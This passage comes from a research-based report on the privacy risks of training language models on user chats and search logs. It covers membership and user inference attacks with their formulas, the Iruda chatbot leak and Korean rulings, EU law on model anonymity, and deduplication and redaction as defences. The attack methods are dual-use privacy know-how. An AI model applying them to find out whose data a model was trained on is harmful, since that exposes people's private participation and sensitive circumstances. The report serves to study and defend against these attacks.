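These results left open whether pre-trained models reveal little about membership or whether the tests were too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this by running LiRA at a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They drew members and non-members at random from the same pool, so the two groups did not differ systematically by date.

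LiRA clearly beat guessing on models trained in the usual way (one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter), but its AUROC was only 0.547 to 0.699. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that to 256 improved AUROC by just 0.2%. AUROC for the model with 1 billion parameters was 0.553, lower than for several smaller ones, probably in part because larger models had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same data, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack.

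The attack worked better when the model trained on the same data more than once. Against a 44-million-parameter model that made one pass over its data, the attack had an AUROC of 0.620. This rose to 0.744 when the model instead made two passes over half the data, which kept the total number of training tokens the same. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. The improvement did not extend to the strictest thresholds, where the attack sometimes detected fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

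Texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect, which fits the finding in *Hubble* that models can forget text from early in training. Longer texts were also easier to detect, so short search queries may be less exposed than conversations, though Hayes and colleagues tested only web documents. Results for individual documents were also unstable. Many training documents had about an even chance of being detected, and changing the order of the training data could reverse the attack's result.

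Membership inference did better than chance at identifying training texts that were impractical to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None of those members was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a text was used in training even when a developer finds that the model never reproduces its training text.

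An outsider would struggle to repeat this attack, which requires similar data, knowledge of the target's design and the money to train 128 models. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what cheaper attacks could achieve in the same setting. They don't rule out better attacks on other models, and fine-tuned models have already proved easier to attack.

### Window by window on fine-tuned models

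The base model gives an attacker a natural reference for the fine-tuned model. Most earlier attacks take the difference or ratio of the two models' average losses. Chen, Du and colleagues examined why this discards useful evidence in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for three passes over 10,000 synthetic texts and measured how much the loss on each token fell. The average fall was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. Most of the improvement came from learning the subject and style, which helped with both groups.

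Fine-tuning improved predictions most on specialist terms that recurred throughout the dataset, so these improvements were almost useless for telling whether a text had been used for fine-tuning. A few such terms could still dominate the average. Training texts and other texts differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, because fine-tuning had hurt predictions slightly less on the training texts.

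Chen and colleagues therefore count small wins instead of averaging. They slide a window of w tokens along a text of n tokens and check whether the fine-tuned model's total loss within each window is lower than the base model's:

score(w) = windows where the fine-tuned model's loss is lower / (n − w + 1)

They average this score over several window sizes. In the invented example below, each number is the drop in loss on one token, and each window is two tokens long.

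| Text | Fall in loss on each token | Average | Windows won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.15 | 4 of 5 |
| Non-member | −0.2, −0.1, 3.0, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.35 | 2 of 5 |

Using the average selects the wrong text because one specialist term has a fall of 3.0. Using windows instead selects the right text, because that term can decide the result only in the windows that contain it.

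Across eleven datasets, the attack detected an average of 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the strongest of thirteen older attacks. Its average AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.754. The next table gives the AUROC, followed by the true positive rate at 1% false positives, for three of the datasets.

| Attack | Khan Academy | Stanford | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
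| Low loss | 0.568; 1.7% | 0.590; 2.3% | 0.587; 2.0% |
| Ratio of average losses | 0.703; 3.7% | 0.781; 8.0% | 0.769; 9.1% |
| Windows | 0.837; 14.6% | 0.854; 19.4% | 0.808; 16.0% |

Low loss alone is a weak signal even on fine-tuned models, so much of the improvement comes from having a good reference. Chen and colleagues also ran a test that considered only which words each text contained. It scored about 0.50 on all three datasets, which is good evidence that members and non-members didn't differ in obvious ways, as they do when researchers split them by date.

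Six of the eleven datasets, including these three, consist of text that a language model wrote in the style of lessons, stories and web pages. Real chats are messier than this text. A six-token search query also contains very few windows, so the method probably loses much of its advantage on short queries.

The attacker also needs the loss on every token of the candidate text, from both models. Anyone who can download a fine-tuned model can compute these losses, and some widely used software for running models can return them over a network. A chat window that shows only replies does not provide them.

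### What a flag is worth

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flags are correct. This depends on how many of the candidates were really in the training data. If π is that share, the chance that a flagged text is a member is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack that detects 6% of members at 1% false positives, slightly better than the strongest older attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members. Among 10,000 candidates, that means 300 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag is right about 86% of the time.

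An attacker who is guessing at queries will have far fewer members on the list. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the log, the same attack would flag 6 members correctly and 99 non-members falsely. Less than 6% of its flags would be right, and it would miss the other 94 members. At the window-based attack's average detection rate of 14.6%, only about 13% of flags would be right.

With a stricter threshold, a larger share of an attack's flags are correct, but the attack finds fewer people. On the Stanford dataset, the window-based attack detected 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If one in a hundred candidates were a member, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

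The managers of Marlow and Pell start with better odds because they already have reason to suspect that a particular person consulted this service. Even an uncertain flag could be enough for them to act on. Someone they wrongly suspected could not easily prove that the model had not been trained on her words.

### From one text to one person

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the exact text or something very close to it. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. Its attacker has a few samples of a person's writing, which need not be in the training data, and wants to know whether the developer fine-tuned on anything by that person. For the woman who asked a chatbot for an appeal letter, the samples might be her posts in a forum for parents of children with epilepsy.

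The attacker compares the fine-tuned model's probability for each sample with a reference model's, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

T = (1/m) · Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

Here x₁, …, x_m are the samples, p is the fine-tuned model's probability for a sample and p_ref is the reference model's. If the fine-tuned model makes three posts 1.5, 0.9 and 2.0 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithms of these ratios are about 0.41, −0.11 and 0.69, and T is their average, about 0.33. The attacker decides that the person took part if T is above a threshold.

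The attack works if people write consistently. A model fine-tuned on a person's messages may learn their vocabulary, their son's name or how they sign off, and so assign higher probability to their other writing too. Kandpal and colleagues call this overfitting to users. As they continued fine-tuning, the model kept improving on new text by people in the training data while getting worse on text by everyone else. The attack worked better as this gap widened.

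They also derived limits on how large T can be on average, given unlimited samples from user u:

log α_u + KL(D_u ‖ D_₋u) < average T ≤ α_u · χ²(D_u ‖ D_₋u)

In this formula, α_u is the user's share of the training data, D_u is the distribution of the user's text, and D_₋u is the distribution of everyone else's. KL and χ² both measure how much two distributions differ, and both are zero if the distributions are identical. The result assumes that the fine-tuned model has perfectly learned the mixture of everyone's text and the reference model has perfectly learned the mixture without user u.

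Suppose half of one person's messages contain a favorite phrase that occurs in only 1% of other people's, and the messages are otherwise alike. Then χ² is about 24. If the person wrote 0.1% of the training data, the average T can't exceed about 0.024, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If the person wrote 2% of it, the upper limit is about 0.49. The lower limit is often uninformative. KL is about 1.6 here, so the lower limit is −5.3 at a share of 0.1% and becomes positive only when the share exceeds about 20%.

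People are therefore more at risk if they contribute a lot of the data or write unlike everyone else, and most at risk if they do both, because the upper limit multiplies the two factors.

### Reddit, news sites and Enron

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on text from half the users in each of three datasets. They kept a tenth of each user's text out of training and used it to try to tell these users from the other half. In the news dataset, each "user" is a website.

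| Dataset | Users | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| News articles | 2,839 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Enron emails | 136 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% |

The order fits the formula. The average Enron employee wrote about 1.5% of the training data, and emails contain names, addresses and signatures. The average Reddit user wrote about 0.04%, and the attack on Reddit users was barely better than guessing at a false positive rate of 1%.

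The Enron figures come from very few people. The training half had about 68 employees, so 4.4% is three of them. The other half was so small that a single mistake would have pushed the false positive rate above 1%. The AUROC of 0.88 is firmer evidence that the attack works on this dataset, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could be nearly certain about someone.

The attack reached an AUROC of 0.73 on Enron with only one email per person. On the news data, its AUROC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. A GPT-Neo model ten times larger was no more vulnerable on the news data, although most studies of memorization find that larger models are more vulnerable. The choice of reference model mattered more than model size. Using GPT-2 as the reference instead of the original GPT-Neo lowered the AUROC on Enron from 0.88 to 0.74.

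Some of this text was probably already in GPT-Neo's pre-training data. Kandpal and colleagues argue that this weakened their attack, because the model would already have been trained on writing by people in both halves.

### Users with a favorite phrase

An average can hide the users most at risk. To study them, Kandpal and colleagues created 180 canary users. They made each one by taking a real user and inserting the same text, 1 to 100 tokens long, into every document by that user.

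A shared phrase of five tokens raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69 on the news data, and one of ten tokens raised it from 0.56 to 0.65 on Reddit. Longer phrases raised it further. Five or ten tokens is about the length of an email sign-off, or of the line about a job or medical condition that some people paste at the start of every chat.

### Which protections worked

Kandpal and colleagues tested five ways of reducing the risk.

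| Measure | Tested on | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | News, with canary users | None |
| Stopping training early | News and Reddit | Little, unless training stops very early |
| Removing each user's duplicates | News | AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.591 |
| Limiting documents per user from 100 to 5 | News, with canary users | AUROC fell from 0.77 to nearly 0.5 |
| Example-level differential privacy | Enron | AUROC fell from 0.881 to between 0.647 and 0.679 |

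Gradient clipping, which caps how much a batch or a single example can change the weights, failed because the canary users' texts did not cause unusually large changes. The cap therefore affected their texts no more than anyone else's. Early stopping failed because the model quickly learned to recognize users. The attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the training on news and 18% of the training on Reddit, long before the model stopped improving at its task.

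Removing duplicates lowered the detection rate from 4.3% to 1.8% at a 1% false positive rate. It helped because 11% of the news articles exactly repeated other text from the same site. Many of these duplicates were scraping errors, such as an app advertisement saved in place of an article. The Reddit and Enron datasets had no such duplicates, but the attack still worked on them, especially on Enron.

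Limiting each user's contribution had the largest effect. It acts directly on α_u and also gives the model fewer examples of the person's habits. This is practical for a provider with millions of users, which could take five chats from each and still have plenty of data, but not for a firm with 136 customers. Adding more users also helps, but less. Using six months of Reddit comments instead of four nearly doubled the number of users and reduced the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.56.

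Example-level differential privacy cut the attack's AUROC on Enron considerably, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack detected between 8.8% and 10.3% of users, compared with 4.4% without the protection. That is six or seven people instead of three, so chance may explain the increase. Even with the weakest guarantee tested, perplexity on new text rose from about 11.4 to 14.4, and training took 24 hours instead of 1.5. Example-level privacy limits what the model reveals about each email, but someone who sent hundreds of emails can still stand out. Kandpal and colleagues recommend user-level guarantees instead, but did not test them.

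### When taking part is the secret

Whether these attacks matter depends on who is in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease, where confirming that someone's data was used also reveals their diagnosis. Confirmation would be similarly revealing for a chatbot trained on messages to a debt charity, an addiction clinic or an employment lawyer. These services are often small, so each client contributes a large share of the data, which makes the attack stronger.

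When a general chatbot trains on most of its users' chats by default, learning that someone's chats were used reveals little more than that they use a popular product. Each person also contributes only a tiny share of the training data, so the Reddit result is a better guide than the Enron one. A heavy user with a distinctive writing style may still be easier to detect than the Reddit average suggests.

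Even then, an attacker could learn something by confirming a single message detailed enough to point to one family. The attacker would need nearly the exact wording. A stranger would rarely have it, but a relative, a colleague or someone who has seen a leaked copy might.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned on every token of emails, comments and articles. The risk could be higher or lower for chats. People tell a chatbot more about themselves, but they also use it for unrelated tasks and paste in text by others, which makes their writing less consistent. Masking the user's words during fine-tuning may also weaken the attack.

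Someone who had opted out of training might want to use the same methods to check whether the provider had complied, but an attack that detects 1.5% of participants while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else can't establish this for one person, and most users can't obtain the probabilities it needs. Providers are better placed to run such tests before releasing a model, as Kandpal and colleagues suggest, because they have the log, the model and the list of people who opted out.

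## Have deployed chatbots leaked private conversations?

At least one has. Iruda, a South Korean chatbot also known as Lee Luda, repeated people's private messages to strangers. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had collected the messages through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love exported their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and paid for an analysis of whether the other person had feelings for them. These conversations included messages from the other person, who had usually not uploaded anything.

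Scatter Lab used these conversations to build a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student and released it on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), the chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Some users saw names, nicknames and home addresses in its replies. Others complained about abusive remarks about minorities, and Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

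### Where Iruda's sentences came from

Scatter Lab used the messages in two ways, according to the summary of the Korean regulator's findings in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The company trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, and it built a separate database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Iruda replied by choosing one sentence from this database, as Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*.

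*이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from Hanyang University, describes how the chatbot chose its replies. The system used a model trained on conversations to process up to ten recent turns of the chat. It searched the database for replies with a suitable meaning, scored them on how well they fitted the conversation, and sent the best one.

The trained model therefore selected the reply, but the wording came from the database. If a reply contained someone's address, a stored message likely contained it, and deleting that message would have stopped the leak immediately. Deleting a log does not remove it from a model that has already memorized it. Iruda's model may also have memorized some of its training messages, but it could not reveal them to users because it only ranked stored sentences. The replies that alarmed users are evidence that the database was badly cleaned, not that the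 model's weights had memorized messages.

In January 2021, Scatter Lab said that neither Iruda's database nor its model could leak personal information, because the database held separate, de-identified sentences and the model stored data only as "vector values" (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). Separating the sentences breaks the link between one person's messages but leaves any address within a sentence intact. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the company as admitting that its filters had missed some names, depending on the context. The regulator concluded that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

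In a second leak, Scatter Lab published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. This leak involved neither the database nor the weights. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and showed whether the people talking were friends or partners.

### The penalty and the civil judgment

In April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of Korea's data protection law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. The company had used the messages of 600,000 people, so the total was about 172 won (15 US cents) per person.

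The two apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission's central finding was that users could not have foreseen from that phrase that a chatbot would show their messages to others. It also found that the company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

The Seoul Eastern District Court reached a similar conclusion on June 12, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data and that the training was scientific research and so needed no consent. The court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports that Scatter Lab appealed.

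In both decisions the main fault was using the messages without proper consent, which can be established without proving that a model memorized them. Korean law on this point is changing. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) reports that the assembly passed new rules on AI data in August 2026. According to *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (Min, 2026), written shortly before the final vote, the bill would let companies, with the commission's approval, develop AI using original, unpseudonymized personal data without consent and for purposes other than the one they collected it for.

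### Iruda's second version

Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in October 2022 with a 2.3-billion-parameter model that writes its own replies. A leak from the weights became possible only with this version. The company says it blocks sentences written by humans and pseudonymized the training data, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that the company also discarded the earlier training data.

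Removing the database ended the deliberate copying of stored messages, but a model that writes text can still reproduce a sentence from its training data. The company's promise, taken literally, is also hard to keep, because almost any log contains common sentences such as "I'm hungry" that a chatbot might also write. Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of replies in a random sample were safe. That figure is weak evidence about memorization, because a random sample would probably miss a rare reply containing one person's address.

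### Incidents that look like memorization

Most well-known leaks of chatbot conversations came from ordinary software faults or public web pages. OpenAI disclosed the first incident in the table below, and *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the others.

| Incident | What other people could see | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Titles of other users' chats, and in some cases the first message of a new chat | A bug in software that held data temporarily |
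| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million lines of logs, including chat histories | A database left open to the public |
| OmniGPT, February 2025 | More than 34 million messages | A data breach |
| Meta AI, reported in July 2025 | Other users' prompts and the replies | A security flaw |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Chats that users had shared by link | Google indexed the shared pages |
| Grok, 2025 | More than 370,000 chats | A share button made them publicly searchable |

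In March 2023, a bug made OpenAI's servers send stored data to the wrong people, so some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' chats in their sidebars. The model played no part, although the leak could easily look like the model revealing its training data. The same bug exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the paid ChatGPT subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI could end the leak by fixing the bug, just as a company can take down a shared page (though copies may survive elsewhere), but neither step would remove anything from a model's weights.

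In January 2023, *Business Insider* reported that a lawyer at Amazon had warned employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information and had mentioned seeing output that closely matched existing company material. If the output did match, employees' chats are only one possible source. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, which left little time for OpenAI to train on those chats and release an updated model. The model could also have learned similar text from public documents, or produced it because programming problems often have common solutions. Without the output, the internal text and the training data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

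Mireshghallah and Li also mention Samsung employees who leaked company information through ChatGPT. The employees entered the information themselves, and it reached OpenAI. That is a leak from Samsung's point of view, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT later repeated the information to anyone else.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a large chatbot reproducing another user's logged conversation from its weights. When Mireshghallah and Li discuss leaks of training data, they cite experiments rather than incidents of this kind. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, since outsiders usually can't check a suspected leak against the provider's logs.

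### Is regurgitation overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to regurgitation, meaning a model's reproduction of its training text. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leaks of training data. Another 43.6% were about the exposure of whole chats, mostly through work on private or decentralized computing, which does little about misleading consent forms or court orders. Less than 8% covered the other three risks in their classification:

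- an AI agent passing on private data that it can access while doing a task,
- a model inferring someone's location or age from harmless-looking details,
- a model gathering scattered public facts about one person.

Their argument rests partly on the incidents in the table and partly on the weakness of attacks on pre-trained models, especially for text that occurs only a few times. They go too far in saying that research has shown that such text poses no significant privacy risk. They cite the GPT-2 extraction experiment for this, but it recovered private individuals' contact details and some passages that occurred in only one training document.

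Their criticism also has an exception that covers most training on user logs. They describe the risks from fine-tuning as "real" and understudied, and say that fine-tuning data commonly includes text from users. Their case for putting less effort into pre-training data is therefore compatible with putting more into models fine-tuned on conversations.

*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, claims more broadly that memorization is rare. Stout calculates a success rate of about 0.1% for the GPT-2 experiment by dividing 604 confirmed passages by more than 600,000 outputs. But the GPT-2 researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so nobody knows how many of the rest were copies.

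Stout also notes that the researchers could confirm memorization only because they had access to the underlying data. He takes this as a sign that extraction is unusual, but it also explains why ordinary users would not report it. Someone who finds their own shared chat on Google has a web address and can recognize their words. When a chatbot repeats a stranger's sentence, the user has no reason to think it is real, and the stranger never sees it. Lists of incidents therefore undercount leaks from model weights more than leaks from web pages.

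This reply doesn't show that there are many hidden leaks. A provider could estimate how many there are by comparing a sample of its chatbot's outputs with the conversations it trained on. Until providers publish such results, the known incidents support a limited version of Mireshghallah and Li's argument. People who want to protect their chats today have better evidence for avoiding public share links than for fearing that the model will recite their chats. But that evidence is of little use for judging the risk from a small firm's fine-tuned chatbot.

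### When does European law treat a model as anonymous?

The dispute over memorization has legal consequences in the European Union, whose General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

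- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers,
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. National regulators decide case by case. They can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data and trained the model, and at how well the model resisted attacks such as extraction and membership inference. A model that anyone can download may need stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use.

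A developer can't pass this test by arguing that weights are just numbers. A prefix test that finds no exact copies may not be enough either, if someone can still confirm that a named person's message was in the training data. But the Board set no numerical limit for an "insignificant" likelihood, and even a very low leak rate can expose many people in a large log.

If a model fails the test for anonymity, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and people may be able to demand that the developer correct or erase their data in it. If it passes, the GDPR does not apply to later uses of the model that involve no personal data, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

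The data protection authority in Hamburg had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model contains fragments of words and the relationships between them rather than information about particular people, so storing the model is not processing personal data. It accepted that a chatbot's inputs and outputs can contain personal data. Stout reaches a similar position from American law. The federal privacy laws he reviews regulate particular organizations, such as health providers and credit agencies, and what they do with identifiable information. He concludes that liability should depend on what a model discloses rather than what its weights might encode.

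This approach makes a court's work easier, because a disclosure is easier to examine than billions of weights. It also avoids treating every invented statement about a person as a leak. But it leaves people without a remedy until somebody notices a disclosure. Stout relies on the claim that unique personal messages rarely reappear. That claim comes mainly from research on web text, so it is less reassuring for a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small firm's support chats.

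Under European law, whether data counts as personal has since come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some have no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The case was not about AI models, but by the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for one holder and not for another. A provider that still has the chat log could match an output to a user, while a firm that downloads the model might have no way to do so.

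## How much do deduplication and redaction help?

Cleaning the log is the easiest protection a developer can try, and European regulators consider how the data was cleaned when they decide whether a model is anonymous. The usual steps are deduplication, which removes repeated text, and redaction, which removes names, numbers and other identifying details. Deduplication works very well on web text but does much less for a query log, because a query that only one person ever typed has no duplicates to remove.

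### Finding exact and near copies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed a method for finding exact copies in very large datasets. A program joins the dataset into one sequence and sorts all its suffixes, meaning every stretch that runs from some position to the end, because comparing every pair of documents would take far too long. Sorting puts repeated text side by side. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" start with the same three letters, so "ana" occurs twice. In a real dataset, the program scans the sorted list once for neighbors that share at least their first 50 tokens and deletes one of the copies.

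Many web pages differ only in a date or a place name, which breaks up exact matches. To find these, Lee and colleagues reduce each document to its set of overlapping five-word runs and compare the sets:

similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either document

A technique called MinHash estimates this similarity from short numerical signatures, so the program can skip most pairs. With their settings, two documents with a similarity of s become a candidate pair with probability

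1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that a pair of texts becomes a candidate is about 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5. The program then runs a slower check on each candidate pair and treats the two texts as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8.

### Results on web text

Lee and colleagues tried both deduplication methods on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each. With the original data, 1.926% of the output tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing exact copies reduced it to 0.138%. The models trained on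 deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the original model, with up to 10% lower perplexity in some cases. Exact matching also removed about 7% of C4's tokens, which reduced the computation needed for training.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed why the reduction is so large. In their tests, models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, so deleting nine of ten copies makes a model generate the passage far less than a tenth as often. Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million samples from each of two models trained by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 distinct training passages of 400 characters, while the model trained on data without exact copies reproduced 68,090.

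Deduplication did less to stop an attacker from recognizing the copies that remained. The AUROC of the zlib test fell from 0.76 to 0.67, but the AUROC of the reference-model test fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reference-model test detected 10% of the passages that occurred once in the training data, a hundred times what guessing would achieve, although Kandpal and colleagues describe the tests as close to chance on these passages.

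Repeated training passes have a similar effect to repeated text, and deduplication doesn't reduce the number of passes. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the number of copied passages, whether or not the text was duplicated. If a small firm deduplicates its support chats and then makes 20 passes over them, the model still trains on every customer's message 20 times.

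### Near-copies that pass the filter

Near-duplicates also increase memorization, though less than identical copies do. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted an invented 100-token passage ten times into each of 100 books, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, and measured memorization with a membership inference attack. When the ten copies were identical, the attack had an AUROC of 0.90. Changing four tokens in the copies lowered it only to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68. With a single copy, it was 0.59. If the four changes are spread evenly through the passage, the copies typically share no run of 50 tokens, so the standard exact filter would leave all ten in the data.

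*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) extended this work to four other models. It expressed the effect of each near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. For example, if nine near-copies help the attack as much as six exact copies, each counts as about 0.67 of a copy. Near-copies with 10% of their tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of a copy, and those with half replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19.

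Shared wording contributed more to memorization than shared meaning. A paraphrase written by another language model counted as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. A near-copy with 15% of its tokens replaced by random words counted as 0.43, even though the replacements often turned the text into nonsense.

Shilov and colleagues then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a web dataset whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and simulated the 50-token filter. Extrapolating from a search of 5% of the data, they estimated that an average of 2,500 near-copies of each passage remained within 20 edits of the original. This doesn't show how common near-copies are for typical text, since the researchers chose heavily repeated passages.

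A news article from Imperial College London, where the researchers work, applied the finding to chatbots (*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*; Ntumba, 2026). In its example, colleagues on a confidential project each ask a chatbot for help with a different summary, slide or set of talking points. Their prompts would pass a deduplication filter, and a model might still piece together the shared content. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Prompts like these may share only a few phrases, so they are closer to the paraphrases, which had a fairly weak effect. Successive drafts of one document match the experiments better. If a woman asks for a firmer version of her appeal letter, the second draft will probably repeat most of the first, including Daniel's name and his illness.

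### Why deduplication does less for queries

The usual deduplication filter matches only repeated text of at least 50 tokens, so it misses nearly all search queries. One of Lee and colleagues' datasets consisted of single sentences from news commentary. About 90% of them were under 50 tokens, and exact matching removed only 0.76% of the dataset's text.

Near-duplicate matching has trouble with short text too. The query "marlow and pell carpets maternity tribunal" contains only two runs of five words, and both include "maternity". If user 20817 retypes the query and gets one letter of that word wrong, the two versions share no five-word run, so their similarity is 0 and the filter would keep both.

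A developer could instead match whole queries and keep one copy of each. This mostly removes harmless text from a search log, such as thousands of copies of "weather". The tribunal query stays in because it was typed only once, and its share of the training data grows. In AOL's log, removing exact copies would raise the share of a query typed once from about one in 21 million to one in 10 million. In *Hubble*, the same number of copies led to more memorization in a smaller dataset, so deduplicating a log could slightly increase the risk to rare queries. Deduplication would also discard the information about popularity that an autocomplete model needs.

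Deduplication is most useful for text that one person repeats, such as a signature or a complaint pasted into several chats. Removing each user's duplicates made people harder to detect in the user-inference experiments on news sites. Lee and colleagues write that deduplication isn't enough for secrets that occur once, and that bank passwords and medical records should never be in training data.

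### Keeping only queries that many people typed

A minimum-user threshold removes rare queries from the training data. The developer chooses a number k and keeps only queries that at least k different people typed. The threshold has to count people rather than searches, because user 20817 might type the tribunal query ten times. With k set at 5, "weather" and probably "sertraline while breastfeeding" would stay, but the tribunal query would be removed, so the model couldn't memorize it from the log.

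The rule discards most distinct queries. Each of AOL's 10 million distinct queries occurred at least once, which leaves about 11 million repeat occurrences. A query typed five times accounts for four of those repeats, so at most 2.75 million queries can have reached five. A threshold of 5 would therefore have removed at least 72% of the distinct queries and about a third of all the searches in the log. A threshold of 50 would have removed at least 97% of the distinct queries. The remaining queries are the ones a search engine already handles best, and the developer loses most of the unusual requests that make a log worth training on.

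Thresholds work even worse for conversations. Almost nobody else will send a chatbot the same message about Daniel's medicine, the rent and the appeal letter, so even a threshold of 2 would remove nearly every long message. A developer could apply the rule to short phrases instead, but a list of common phrases is a poor substitute for conversations for training a chatbot.

A query that passes the threshold can still do harm. If five employees of Marlow and Pell search for the same tribunal, the managers might learn that several of their staff are considering a claim. Someone who controls several accounts can also exploit a fixed threshold. Suppose k is 5 and the managers type the tribunal query from four accounts of their own. If the search engine later suggests the query, and nothing else in its training explains the suggestion, at least one other person probably typed it. Differential privacy,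 the subject of the next section, is designed to limit what such a test can reveal.

### Removing names and numbers

Redaction keeps the query but removes the parts that identify someone. Software can find card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses by their format. Names and places are harder to find, so developers usually rely on named entity recognition, in which a model labels the words that refer to people, organizations or locations. The software then deletes these words or replaces them with a marker such as "[NAME]".

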